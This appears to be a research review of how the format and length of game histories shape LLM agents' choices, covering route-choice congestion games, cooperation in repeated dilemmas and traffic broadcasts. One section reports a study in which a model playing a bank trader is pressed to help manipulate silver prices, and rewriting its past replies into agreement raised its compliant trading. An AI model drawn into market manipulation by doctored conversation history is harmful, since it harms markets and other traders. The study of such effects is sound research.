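The formats closest to equilibrium differed from the one closest to human play. The summarised format with payoffs and own actions produced 15.90, the nearest result to the human average. The two PE formats, which contain the information that the people had, produced 4.74 and 10.88. In these two layouts, giving the model the same information as the people did not make it play like them.

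### Two roads and an average of nine

Without the link, half the drivers should end up on each road. Judging by the averages, they did in nearly every format.

| Format | Average on O-L-D | Average on O-R-D | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat, PE | 9.03 | 8.97 | 7.26 |
| Full chat, PO | 8.97 | 9.03 | 7.24 |
| Full chat, RE | 8.98 | 9.02 | 6.71 |
| Full chat, RO | 8.79 | 9.21 | 7.99 |
| Summarised, PE | 8.90 | 9.10 | 3.52 |
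| Summarised, PO | 9.35 | 8.65 | 2.27 |
| Summarised, RE | 8.75 | 9.25 | 2.94 |
| Summarised, RO | 7.86 | 10.14 | 2.11 |

The standard deviations in the last column reverse the ranking given by the averages, in which the full chats look excellent and the summarised format with regrets and own actions looks worst. If all 18 drivers switched back and forth between routes together, much as GPT-4o's commuters did in Wang and colleagues' study, the average would still be exactly nine, but the standard deviation would be 9. The full chats have standard deviations of 6.7 to 8.0, not far from that extreme.

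The figures in the last column are almost certainly standard deviations, which measure how much the traffic varied from round to round. Goodyear and colleagues describe them as standard errors, which would measure the uncertainty of the averages. But with three or more runs, the standard error of a number between 0 and 18 cannot exceed 6, and all four full-chat figures are larger than that.

The researchers' measure for this network avoids the problem with averages because they counted the drivers on the quieter road in each round before averaging over rounds. The quieter road carried about 15 percent of drivers with full chats and about 40 percent with summaries, where a perfect split would give 50. With 18 drivers, those shares are roughly a 15–3 split and an 11–7 split. In a 15–3 split, the 15 drivers on the busy road each have a regret of 110, so the average over all 18 drivers is 92.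 In an 11–7 split, the 11 drivers on the busy road each have a regret of 30, so the average is 18. This fits the reported result that regret was four to five times lower with summaries.

Forty percent of drivers on the quieter road is about what random choice would produce. If each of the 18 drivers picks a road at random, the quieter road carries 41 percent of them on average, and the number on each road has a standard deviation of 2.1. The average split therefore can't show whether drivers have learned to share the roads, but the change over time suggests that drivers with summaries did. For each run, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the round number and the distance from the 9–9 split. With summaries the correlation was negative, so the drivers got closer to an even split as the game went on, a trend that random choice would not produce. With full chats the correlation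 was near zero and varied a lot between runs. Drivers with summaries also changed roads less often.

The layout of a full chat may explain why it makes drivers move as a herd. The newest message contains only the last round's result, and older results are scattered through a long conversation. A summary shows all the rounds together just before the model has to choose. Drivers who look only at the last round will tend to switch together to the road that was quieter. A driver who looks at ten rounds can see the crowd move back and forth, and so has less reason to switch to whichever road was quieter last time.

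### What a driver can work out from one number

The choice between a driver's own actions and everyone's actions looks like a choice about how much information to provide. On the two-road network, it mostly isn't. Let n be the number of drivers on the road that a driver took, including that driver. The trip costs 10n + 210 and the driver starts with 400 points, so

payoff = 400 − (10n + 210) = 190 − 10n.

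A payoff of 60 means that n = 13, so 5 drivers took the other road and the regret is 70. Showing the model the route counts or the regret therefore adds no information beyond the payoff.

Working backwards from regret is nearly as easy. A switch would make the driver number 19 − n on the other road, so the saving is 10n − 10(19 − n), or

regret = 20n − 190, if this is above zero.

A regret of 70 gives n = 13 again. But if nine or fewer drivers were on the driver's road, switching would not have helped, so the regret is zero. The payoff in such a round could have been anywhere from 100, in a 9–9 split, to 180, if the driver was alone on the road. A history of own actions and regrets therefore contains slightly less information than the other formats, because it doesn't show the payoff in rounds with zero regret.

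Adding the link changes these calculations. Working through the costs gives the following, with O-R-D as the mirror image of O-L-D:

| Route taken | Payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| O-L-D | 10 + 10 × drivers on O-R-D | 20 + 10 × drivers on O-L-D |
| O-L-R-D (the link) | 220 − 10 × drivers on the link | Always 0 |

A driver on O-L-D can work out from its payoff how many drivers took O-R-D, but not how the rest split between O-L-D and the link. From its regret, it can work out only how many drivers took O-L-D. On this network, then, the route counts contain information that a driver can't derive from its own result, and payoffs and regrets contain different information.

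These calculations separate comparisons that change only the presentation from comparisons that also change the information. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, draw a similar line between changing how a fixed simulation is presented to the model and changing the simulated system itself. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the comparisons fall out like this:

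| Comparison | Two roads | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat or summary | Same results of past rounds | Same results of past rounds |
| Payoff or regret, with everyone's actions | Same information | Same information |
| Payoff or regret, own actions only | Regret omits the split when it is zero | Different information |
| Everyone's or own actions, with payoffs | Same information | Own actions omit part of the traffic |
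| Everyone's or own actions, with regrets | Own actions omit the split when regret is zero | Own actions omit part or all of the traffic |

The clearest case is the two-road network with payoffs, where the route counts are redundant because GPT-4o could have calculated them itself. In the full chats, the spread was almost the same without the counts (7.24) as with them (7.26). In the summaries, it rose from 2.27 without the counts to 3.52 with them. If that difference is real, GPT-4o's route choices were less steady when it was shown the counts. Goodyear and colleagues also find fewer changes of road when drivers see only their own actions. They suggest that less information about others stabilises play, but in this case the amount of information was the same. The counts may have mattered because they drew the model's attention to the other drivers.

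The pattern is less consistent when the history contains regrets. Leaving out the other drivers' actions reduced the spread from 2.94 to 2.11 in the summaries but increased it from 6.71 to 7.99 in the full chats. The full chat with regrets and own actions therefore had the largest spread of any format on two roads, although it was almost perfect with the link.

### Regret as a worked answer

On the linked network, no history can change which route is best, because the link is a dominant choice. In two runs with full chats, regrets and own actions, the number of drivers on the link did not change in 40 rounds. The first round has no history, so in these runs the rules alone must have determined how many drivers took the link. But a driver that fails to work out the best route from the rules has to learn from experience, and then it matters a great deal whether it is shown payoffs or regrets.

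Comparing payoffs from different rounds can mislead a driver, because the traffic may have changed between them. Suppose a driver takes O-L-D early in the game, when nobody uses the link and the traffic splits 9–9, and earns 100 points. Later it tries the link, when everybody else is using it too, and earns 40. O-L-D now looks like the better route, but the link would have earned the driver 210 in the first of these rounds, and O-L-D would have earned it 10 in the second.

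Showing regret avoids this problem because regret compares routes within a single round. The same driver would see a regret of 110 for O-L-D and 0 for the link. Only the link gives a regret of zero, so a driver who has tried it once just has to repeat the choice that produced a zero.

In the regret formats, the experimenter's program compares the routes before the model sees the history. Comparing payoffs with regrets in prompts that show everyone's actions isolates the effect of this help, because a driver who sees the route counts could calculate the regret itself. Showing regrets instead of payoffs improved the result by 5.2 drivers in the full chats and 6.5 in the summaries.

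The regret formats make a congestion game an easier test of reasoning because a program has already done some of the reasoning for the model. A model that scores 17 with regrets has therefore not necessarily understood more than one that scores 11 with payoffs. If the aim is only to build agents that choose well, using a program to calculate regret is sensible and takes little compute.

Regret alone does not explain the results. In the full chats with regrets, an average of 17.52 drivers took the link when they saw only their own actions, but only 9.90 did when they also saw the route counts. Both groups saw the zeros. The counts most likely made the difference by leading the model to think about where the crowd would go next, which does not affect the right choice. In the summaries, adding the same counts lowered the number by only 0.35, perhaps because zeros are easier to notice when the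 entries are listed one below another.

### What the "summary" leaves out

The summarised histories in this experiment leave out the model's own replies but keep the results of every round. By round 40, they contain an entry for each of the 39 earlier rounds, with the same numbers as the full chat. The experiment therefore provides no support for replacing past rounds with averages or a short description, as Wang and colleagues' study did with smoothed travel times.

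Dropping the replies has several consequences at once:

- The prompt becomes much shorter, since each reply contains step-by-step reasoning.
- The results of different rounds move next to one another.
- Less text separates the rules from the choice.
- The model no longer reads its own earlier arguments, including the bad ones. In a full chat, a faulty inference from round three is still there in round 40.

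Any of these could explain why drivers did better with summaries. Goodyear and colleagues think the simpler and more structured prompt is the likely cause, citing earlier evidence that models have trouble finding relevant information in very long prompts. Their explanation is reasonable, but their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. One test would be to keep the chat layout and cut each reply down to the chosen route. If the herding stopped, the reasoning was the cause. Another test would be to keep the summary and add the old reasoning at the end.

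The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare studies. According to Goodyear and colleagues, earlier studies of repeated games used either a running chat or a compact record, with no agreed reason for choosing one over the other. Erratic play in a chat-based study may be due to a weakness in the model, or to the model rereading dozens of its own replies.

### Rules that do not match the history

According to the rules at the start of every prompt, the driver will learn after each round how many drivers chose each route and what its own payoff was. Only two of the eight formats, the PE ones, provide both. Drivers who see only their own actions never get the route counts, drivers who see regrets never get their payoff, and drivers who see regrets and only their own actions get neither. The rules as printed in the paper also do not define "regret".

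The mismatch between the rules and the history is a confound. If a format without route counts gives a different result, the cause could be either the missing counts or the mismatch. A model might respond as if the record were incomplete, or interpret the word "regret" in its everyday sense and avoid whatever caused it.

The mismatch between the rules and the format probably wasn't decisive. On the linked network, the formats with the worst mismatch came closest to equilibrium, so the mismatch at least did not confuse the model enough to ruin its play. But it could have contributed to the smaller differences, and changing one sentence of the rules to fit each format would remove it.

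### People with more and less feedback

Experiments with people have also varied what drivers learn about the rest of the traffic. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, and everyone's travel time is 30. Six groups learned only the travel time on the road they had chosen, and six others learned the travel times on both roads.

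Both sets of groups were close to equilibrium on average, with 5.98 and 6.06 drivers on the side road, but the traffic kept fluctuating to the end of the session. The standard deviation was between 1.5 and 1.9 drivers in every group, a little less than in GPT-4o's steadiest formats and about a quarter of that in its full chats, although the roads were different.

People who knew only their own travel time changed roads slightly more often than people who were given more information (4.8 changes per round in a group of 18, against 4.3), though the statistical evidence for this difference is modest. GPT-4o, by contrast, changed roads less when it saw only its own actions.

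The two results don't conflict, because the human participants needed the extra feedback to learn the travel time on the other road and GPT-4o did not. Selten and colleagues did not tell their participants the formulas for travel time. They said only that the main road was faster if equal numbers chose both. Without the extra feedback, a participant could find out the travel time on the other road only by taking it, and the researchers think that this is why people with less feedback changed roads more. GPT-4o had the formulas, so it could calculate the other road's travel time without switching and had no need to explore. If the human participants had known the formulas, someone with a travel time of 30 on the main road could have worked out that 12 drivers were on it, that 6 were on the side road and that the side road also took 30. The extra feedback would then have been redundant, as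 the route counts were in GPT-4o's two-road prompts.

People also react to the same news in different ways, which helps keep them from all leaving a crowded road together. Selten and colleagues classified 44 percent of participants as direct responders, who tend to change roads after a bad trip. Another 14 percent tended to change after a good trip, apparently because they expected a quiet road to attract a crowd. The remaining 42 percent showed no strong tendency. Eighteen copies of one model all react the same way unless chance or the prompt makes them differ.

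Gisches and Rapoport compared people who learned everyone's routes and payoffs with people who learned only their own payoff, on networks with and without a Braess link. Choices converged to equilibrium in both conditions. But when GPT-4o was shown payoffs, leaving out everyone's actions added 3.5 drivers to the link in the full chats and 5.0 in the summaries. GPT-4o's sensitivity to this omission does not simulate how human drivers respond to information.

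### Sixteen explanations from one model

Goodyear and colleagues read some of the reasoning the model wrote before its choices to find out why the formats differ. Their main overview draws on 16 answers, one for each combination of format and network, each from one driver in the last round of one run.

In several of these answers, the driver predicted that a route would become crowded and then chose it anyway. On the two-road network, a driver shown the full chat, payoffs and its own actions noted that O-L-D had been crowded, predicted that many drivers would move to O-R-D, and then moved there too. A driver shown the full chat, regrets and everyone's actions made the same mistake with the routes reversed. A driver shown a summary of its own regrets stayed on O-R-D because its regret there had been low for some time.

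On the linked network, one driver was shown the full chat history with payoffs and everyone's actions. It avoided every route starting with O-L because of congestion and reasoned that O-R-D would be quieter because nobody was using it. It was right about the traffic, but O-R-D still gave a lower payoff than the link. Another driver, shown a summary of payoffs and everyone's actions, reasoned that the link would become a bad choice if everyone else thought the same way. That would be a good argument on the two-road network, but the link gives the highest payoff even when everyone takes it.

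Drivers shown regrets mostly wrote that the link had always given zero regret. In all four regret formats on the linked network, they gave this as a reason to stay with the link or at least noted its consistency.

These examples fit the numbers well and suggest that showing GPT-4o payoffs and route counts makes it more likely to try to predict the crowd, which it does badly, while showing it regrets makes it more likely to repeat what worked. But the researchers call the observations anecdotal, and 16 answers are too few to establish how common each mistake was. The answers also come from the last round, when drivers in different formats had very different histories, which makes causes hard to identify. A driver who writes that the link always gives zero regret may be explaining a habit that began 35 rounds earlier for some other reason. A model's written reasoning is also not a reliable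 record of what produced its choice.

A stronger test would write one fixed sequence of past rounds in each of the eight formats and ask the model for its next move a few hundred times per format. All the differences would then come from the format, with no feedback from one round to the next. The actual experiment measures how a format affects 18 drivers whose choices become one another's history, which is also worth knowing. A small bias in each driver can grow into a large swing in the traffic, so a difference of 13 drivers on the link does not mean that the format had an equally large effect on any single decision.

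### Beyond GPT-4o and these roads

Goodyear and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, on one pair of networks, and they name other games and newer reasoning models as next steps. A model that reliably works out the dominant route from the rules should take the link however the history is presented. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far better at mathematics, so the largest differences in the table may well have disappeared. With only two roads, where the rules alone don't settle the choice, the form of the history could still affect a strong model's choice.

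*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares long-form and summarised descriptions outside repeated games, in tasks where a model has to respond to a changing environment. Ye and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence from repeated games. They wrote the history of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. When two copies of a model played each other, the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. For three other models, the largest differences ranged from 1.0 to 13.8 points, and none was statistically significant. Ye and colleagues did not compare a running chat with a compact record, the contrast that made the biggest difference in the two-road game.

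## How long the history is and what it contains

In the road-network experiment with GPT-4o, the full chat and the summary covered the same rounds, but the summary was much shorter and left out the model's own replies. A history can vary in at least four ways, and an experiment that changes several of them together can't show which one mattered:

- how many past rounds the prompt covers
- whether something shorter, such as an average or a brief description, replaces the individual rounds
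- whether the record is a table, prose or a set of symbols
- whether the record includes what the model itself wrote earlier

Leaving out old rounds changes the experimental design because it takes information away from the players, while turning a table into prose changes only how the information is presented. Compressing the history can do either, depending on whether the shorter version keeps everything a player needs.

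### More past rounds, less cooperation

*The Memory Curse* varied how many past rounds the prompt showed and kept the format the same. Seven open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters judging by their names, played four games for 500 rounds against copies of themselves. The prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. Each round was one short line with the players' moves and the payoff, without the model's earlier reasoning.

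One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other three also set individual gain against the common good:

- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or put it into a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each point contributed. Everyone earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, 2 points then pass from the higher claimant to the lower. Undercutting a claim of 5 with a claim of 4 therefore earns 6. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
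- In the trust game, both players earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect. One player can earn 20 by defecting while the other cooperates and gets nothing. The other player doesn't have this temptation, because defecting against a cooperator earns it 6 instead of 10.

The paper counts 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing a decline. In 15 of them, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80. The other three involved Mistral 7B, whose cooperation in the trust game fell only from 37.8 to 34.8 percent. The paper calls the remaining ten immune on the grounds that cooperation never fell below 95 percent, but in one of them it fell to 90.

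In the trust game, six of the seven models cooperated less as the history got longer, but only two did so in the prisoner's dilemma. The other five cooperated in nearly every round of that game at all history lengths from one round to 80. A study of the prisoner's dilemma alone would have missed most of the effect.

There was no common length at which cooperation broke down. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, fell from 92 percent with two visible rounds to 36 percent with five. Its larger sibling GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated 99 percent of the time with five rounds in the trust game, then dropped to 58 percent with ten and 15 percent with 20. With no history at all, most models cooperated very little, which makes sense because nobody could reward or punish anything. (The prompt still told them that the other player would see their move in later rounds, which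 was false in that condition.)

One of the steepest declines is partly a product of how cooperation is measured. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate in the traveller's dilemma fell from 89 to 8 percent, but its average payoff only fell from 4.85 to 3.97. The pairs had settled on claiming 4 instead of 5, which counts as not cooperating. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate fell by a similar amount in the same game, but its payoff fell from 4.77 to 2.43, so in that case the players did substantially lower each other's payoffs.

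The researchers ran each setting only three times, and the results sometimes varied widely between runs. With 40 visible rounds in the traveller's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34 percent cooperation with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which is about what would result if it cooperated throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game, the paper reports 5 percent in one place and 21 percent in another for what appears to be the same condition. The overall pattern is too consistent to be chance, but the individual figures are imprecise.

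### Old defections or just a long prompt?

When the prompt shows the last 80 rounds, a defection and the retaliation that followed stay in it for 80 rounds, but when it shows only the last two, the defection drops out almost at once. *The Memory Curse* therefore treats a short history as a kind of enforced forgiveness.

To find out which player reduces cooperation, the researchers gave the two players in a game different history lengths. In the trust game, the player shown 80 past rounds cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner, which was shown two, across five models. However, the player with the short history was always Player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the role could have contributed to the gap.

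The public goods game avoids this problem because all its players have the same payoffs. In groups with one short-history player and two long-history players, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 38 percent of the time with the short history and 5 percent with the long one. For Mistral 7B the figures were 71 and 49 percent. The gap was small or absent for the other three models. Mixed groups of Llama 4 Scout contributed about 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when everyone had a short history and 46 percent when everyone had a long one. This last result doesn't fit the paper's account of distrust spreading from the players with long histories.

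A longer history contains more defections and also makes the prompt longer. To separate these two effects, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in the trust game.

| | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
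| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |

Length alone can't explain the collapse, because the histories in the last two columns are equally long. All five models cooperated more with the invented rounds than with the two real rounds alone, so the invented rounds must have given the players a reason to cooperate as well as removing old defections. Length could still reduce cooperation somewhat on its own, and testing this would require filler that has nothing to do with cooperation, such as the records of an unrelated game.

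A second version of the control, in the traveller's dilemma, compared invented rounds that were all cooperative with invented rounds that mixed cooperation and defection. With two real rounds at the end, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42 percent of the time after the cooperative record and 3 percent after the mixed one. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 52 and 29 percent. The other three models cooperated at least 94 percent of the time with either record.

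The invented rounds always changed both players' past moves, so a model may have cooperated either because its partner looked trustworthy or because it was continuing what looked like its own habit. Copying certainly happened in at least one case. In round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's entire reasoning was the record of round 499, followed by the same move. Changing only one player's past moves would separate reciprocity from copying, but the paper reports no such test.

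### Reasoning about a long record

The researchers also repeated the games with a prompt that asked only for the move. At 80 visible rounds, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and the same in seven. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game, where it cooperated 7 percent of the time with reasoning and 100 percent without. *The Memory Curse* suggests that written reasoning lets a model list old defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

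This can't be the whole explanation, because even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the trust game fell from 91 to 2 percent, about as far as with it. OpenAI built that model to reason before it answers, though, so telling it not to explain may not have stopped it from reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 12B contributed to the public pool only when it saw exactly three past rounds, and then it did so 79 percent of the time. Several other models' results also jump at three rounds, to roughly their levels with reasoning. This looks more like a mix-up in the data than a real effect, but it doesn't affect the comparison at 80 rounds.

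In another experiment, Mistral 7B was trained on about 1,750 samples of reasoning from the public goods game, filtered for language about future rounds. With 80 past rounds visible, training raised its cooperation rate from 50 to almost 100 percent in that game and from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, which was not in the training data. The paper presents this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects against the decline. But 98 percent of the reasoning that passed the filter ended in a cooperative move, and the model also cooperated far more than before training when only two rounds were visible, so it may simply have learned to cooperate. Testing it against a program that always defects would help distinguish these explanations, since a player that looks ahead should stop cooperating there.

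### Replacing the record with a summary

Wong and colleagues tested real compression, though in single-player tasks. Their models solved the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs) and moved around simple grid worlds. In one condition, the prompt contained the record of past steps. In the other, the same model wrote a summary of at most 25 tokens after every step, which replaced the record.

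The summary helped seven of eight models in the Tower of Hanoi, with statistically significant gains for four of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.46 to 0.70, while the smallest model fell from 0.16 to 0.08. In Messenger, a game about fetching and delivering a message without meeting an enemy, four models improved and four got worse. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.53 to 1.00. In a door-opening task, Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 0.80 to 0.40, though with only ten runs this could be chance.

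Bad summaries caused some of the failures. Some left out how far away things were, and others reported that the player had picked up an object when it hadn't. For three models, the researchers therefore also tried an exact summary of the puzzle, written by a program. In this test, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full record, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the exact one. The smallest model's scores fell from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0 in the same order, so even an exact summary didn't help it.

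The Tower of Hanoi suits compression unusually well because a player needs to know only the current position of the disks. A repeated game has no such position, and what a player needs to know depends on its strategy. A player using tit-for-tat needs only the other player's last move, and one using grim trigger needs to know only whether the other player has ever defected. Noticing that a partner takes turns requires the order of several moves. A summary that gives a partner's cooperation rate as 50 percent would fit a partner that alternates, one that tosses a coin, and one that cooperated for the first half of the game and then stopped, although these partners call for different responses.

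The grid-world results therefore support using summaries that keep the information a decision requires, but they don't show that a researcher should summarise the history of a game. Wong and colleagues didn't test a compromise that summarises the earlier rounds and gives the most recent ones in full.

### Tables, prose and symbols

Ye and colleagues changed the layout of the history but kept every round in it. They added statistics, such as cooperation rates and total payoffs, to the full record. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of format, but it does not test compression.

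GPT-5.2 cooperated 6.2 points less after a plain narrative than after a plain table. Adding statistics lowered its cooperation by 1.3 points with the table and raised it by 1.8 points with the narrative. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 13.8 points more after a narrative with statistics than after a plain table, but this difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs per format. So there is no evidence that one layout generally makes models more cooperative.

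The effect of the format also depended on the opponent. Adding statistics to the narrative changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by an average of 11.4 points against four fixed programs, but by only 2.3 points when two copies of the model played each other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, switching from a plain table to a narrative with statistics changed cooperation by only 1.8 points against the programs, but by 13.8 against a copy of itself. Testing formats only against fixed programs can therefore miss an effect that appears when models play each other, or find one that is much smaller when they do.

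These differences are small compared with the effect of changing the persona's layout in the same game, which moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points.

Symbols caused more trouble for the older open models that Wong and colleagues tested. In the Tower of Hanoi, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 when the prompt described the disks in prose, 0.27 when it used a dictionary (a structured list of pegs and their disks) and 0.22 when it used a grid of numbers. Some models read the −1 that marked an empty space as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored higher with the dictionary (0.45) than with prose (0.33), but the difference was not significant. These formats described the current position, not the history, so the results are only indirect evidence about how to write down past rounds.

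### The model's own earlier words

The most direct evidence on how a model's past replies affect its later choices comes from a simulated market. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had Gemma 3 12B play a silver trader at Deutsche Bank. A trader at UBS repeatedly asked it for help pushing the price up or down, in requests taken from chats quoted in a real court case. Each simulation ran to about 40,000 tokens, with the whole conversation in the prompt.

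Margolin edited the agent's earlier chat replies in saved decisions, left its trades unchanged, and measured the probability that the model would place its next order in the direction UBS wanted. Replacing earlier refusals with replies from other simulations in which the agent had complied raised this probability by 3.5 percentage points. Replacing every earlier reply with a scripted agreement raised it by 14.6 points. The market and the requests were the same in each comparison, so the increases came from the changes to the agent's own replies.

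This is less clearly imitation. A trader who has told UBS "yes" several times has made a promise, and the model may have been trying to keep it. In another experiment, Margolin inserted the real Deutsche Bank trader's messages into the conversation as though the agent had written them. The agent's trades didn't change detectably. It went along with 12 percent of requests without the messages and 10 to 17 percent with them. But the share of requests it agreed to in words rose from 15 percent to as much as 39 percent. Past words seem to influence future words more easily than they influence actions, and Margolin could not identify what made the model's own phrasing more effective than the human's.

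The study is a working manuscript that tests one small model in one market. It makes it more plausible that GPT-4o's drivers in the road-network study did worse with full chats partly because they kept rereading their own bad reasoning. It does not confirm this, because the drivers made no promises to anyone and Margolin never tested simply removing the replies.

*The Memory Curse* shows that a long history can change play without any of this, since its prompts never contained the models' earlier words.

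### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement about long and short histories disappears once it is clear what each study changed.

| | Past rounds or steps shown | What the shorter or alternative version changed | Model's own earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Memory Curse* | 0 to 80 | Dropped older rounds | Never included |
| Wong and colleagues | Up to 10, 30 or 128 steps, depending on the task | Replaced the record with at most 25 tokens | Only in the summaries, which the model wrote |
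| Ye and colleagues | All, at most 9 | Changed the layout or added statistics | Never included |
| Margolin | Whole conversation | Nothing shortened; edited the agent's replies | Included and rewritten |
| Goodyear and colleagues | All, at most 39 | Dropped the replies but kept every result | In the full chats only |

Game length probably explains part of the difference between the two studies of the prisoner's dilemma. In a ten-round game, a model never sees more than nine past rounds, and conflict between the players has little time to become habitual. Some models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated much less with ten visible rounds than with two, but they were playing 500-round games. Ye and colleagues also told the players when the game would end, while the players in the longer games expected another round with 99 percent probability. There is also no reason to expect a change of layout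 to have the same effect as removing 78 rounds.

The number of players could even reverse the effect of a long history. More history might ruin cooperation between two players, because each can keep retaliating for old defections, but make traffic more stable by discouraging many drivers from switching roads at once. Goodyear and colleagues always showed every past round, so we can't tell from their experiment whether this happens.

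Newer models may also handle long histories better. Ye and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and other commercial models, while the steep declines come from smaller open ones. Size alone doesn't explain the declines, though. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 93 to 7 percent between two and 80 visible rounds, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B stayed at 98. The two studies have no model in common, so comparing them can't separate the effect of model generation from that of game length. Running GPT-5.2 or a newer model through the 500-round trust game with two and with 80 visible rounds would be a good first step toward separating them.

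## Traffic reports, tips and warnings as part of the experiment

A driver's history is mostly private because much of it concerns the driver's own trips. A broadcast is a message about traffic that every driver receives before choosing a route, so it can push them all in the same direction. It can also change the traffic it describes. If every driver hears that Route B is clear and takes it, Route B will no longer be clear. A forecast that prevents itself from coming true is called self-defeating.

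In *Route Decision Behaviour in a Commuting Scenario*, Klügl and Bazzan (2004) simulated 18 simple drivers choosing between the main road and side road from Selten and colleagues' experiment, where 12 drivers take the main road in equilibrium. Each driver announced a choice, the program computed a forecast from the announcements, and the drivers could then reconsider. When all of them reacted to the forecast, an average of only 9.1 took the main road. When three quarters of them ignored it, 11.8 did, and the average reward rose from 7.4 to 9.8. They also found that traffic was steadier if drivers stayed on their chosen road when the forecast was only somewhat unfavourable.

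Those drivers followed a formula, whereas a language model also processes the wording of a forecast and can reason about what others who receive it will do.

### Four broadcasts on two equal roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how much a single sentence can affect route choice. Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, with the reasoning setting switched off, chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes if n of the N drivers choose the same road, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 minutes if all 50 take one road.

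The program assigned the roads at random in round one. From round two, each driver read the rules, a phrase about how much slow commutes bothered it, its own roads and travel times from the last five days, and the day's broadcast. The researchers compared four broadcasts:

- no report
- the previous day's travel times on both roads
- a tip that named the road with fewer drivers the day before, such as "Traffic advisory: Route B is currently less crowded"
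- the same tip plus a warning that many drivers would probably see it and move to Route B, which might then become congested

They ran each version ten times and measured rounds 6 to 60. The travel times and the shares of drivers changing roads are medians over the ten runs.

| Broadcast | Mean travel time, minutes | Drivers on the road that was quieter the day before | Drivers changing roads each day |
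|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Travel times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |

Drivers who chose their route by tossing a fair coin every morning would average 60.8 minutes, so none of the four groups did better than chance. Adding the warning to the tip increased travel time by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten pairs of runs, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck.

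Without a report, the drivers crowded onto whichever road had been quieter the day before, much as GPT-4o's commuters had in Wang and colleagues' study. In one run, 29 drivers were on the slower road. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 drivers were on the other road the next day. With the warning, nearly all the drivers stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. The two groups had nearly the same average travel time, but the crowding came from drivers switching together in the first group and staying on the same road in the second.

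The travel times and the tip contained almost no new information. The times on the two roads always add up to 120 minutes, so a driver whose trip took 95 minutes could work out that the other road took about 25. The prompt gave the times only for a nearly empty, a half-full and a full road, but that is enough for a good estimate. These broadcasts were therefore close to representation changes, like the route counts on Goodyear and colleagues' two-road network. The warning added a prediction about the other drivers that nobody could calculate from past trips.

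Traffic reports can lengthen trips for drivers that follow a formula. In a simulation run for comparison, each driver kept a running estimate of each road's travel time and usually picked the faster one. These drivers averaged 61 minutes without a report and 91 minutes when a report gave them the travel times. Without a report, each driver learned only from its own trips, so their estimates differed. The report moved all their estimates in the same direction. The simulation covers only one formula with one set of parameters, but it shows that a traffic report won't necessarily bring an improvement like the one GPT-5.4 mini's drivers had.

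### Why the warning defeats itself

A driver who is warned that others are about to crowd Route B has a reason to avoid it. If every driver acts on the warning, the crowding doesn't happen, and Route B is still the quieter road the next morning. The program then sends the same tip and warning, and the drivers avoid Route B again.

Suppose 47 drivers are on Route A and 3 on Route B. A trip on Route A takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. A driver who switches alone becomes the fourth on Route B and takes 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Each of the 47 could save 68.8 minutes by switching alone, so the split is far from a Nash equilibrium. At 25–25, a driver who switched would go from 60 minutes to 61.6.

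The drivers could have discovered this from experience, but they didn't. The researchers continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in every one. In smaller runs with 20 drivers, the few who reached the quiet road nearly always went back to the crowded one the next day, even though their trip had been fast. Showing drivers their full history instead of five days of it did not help either.

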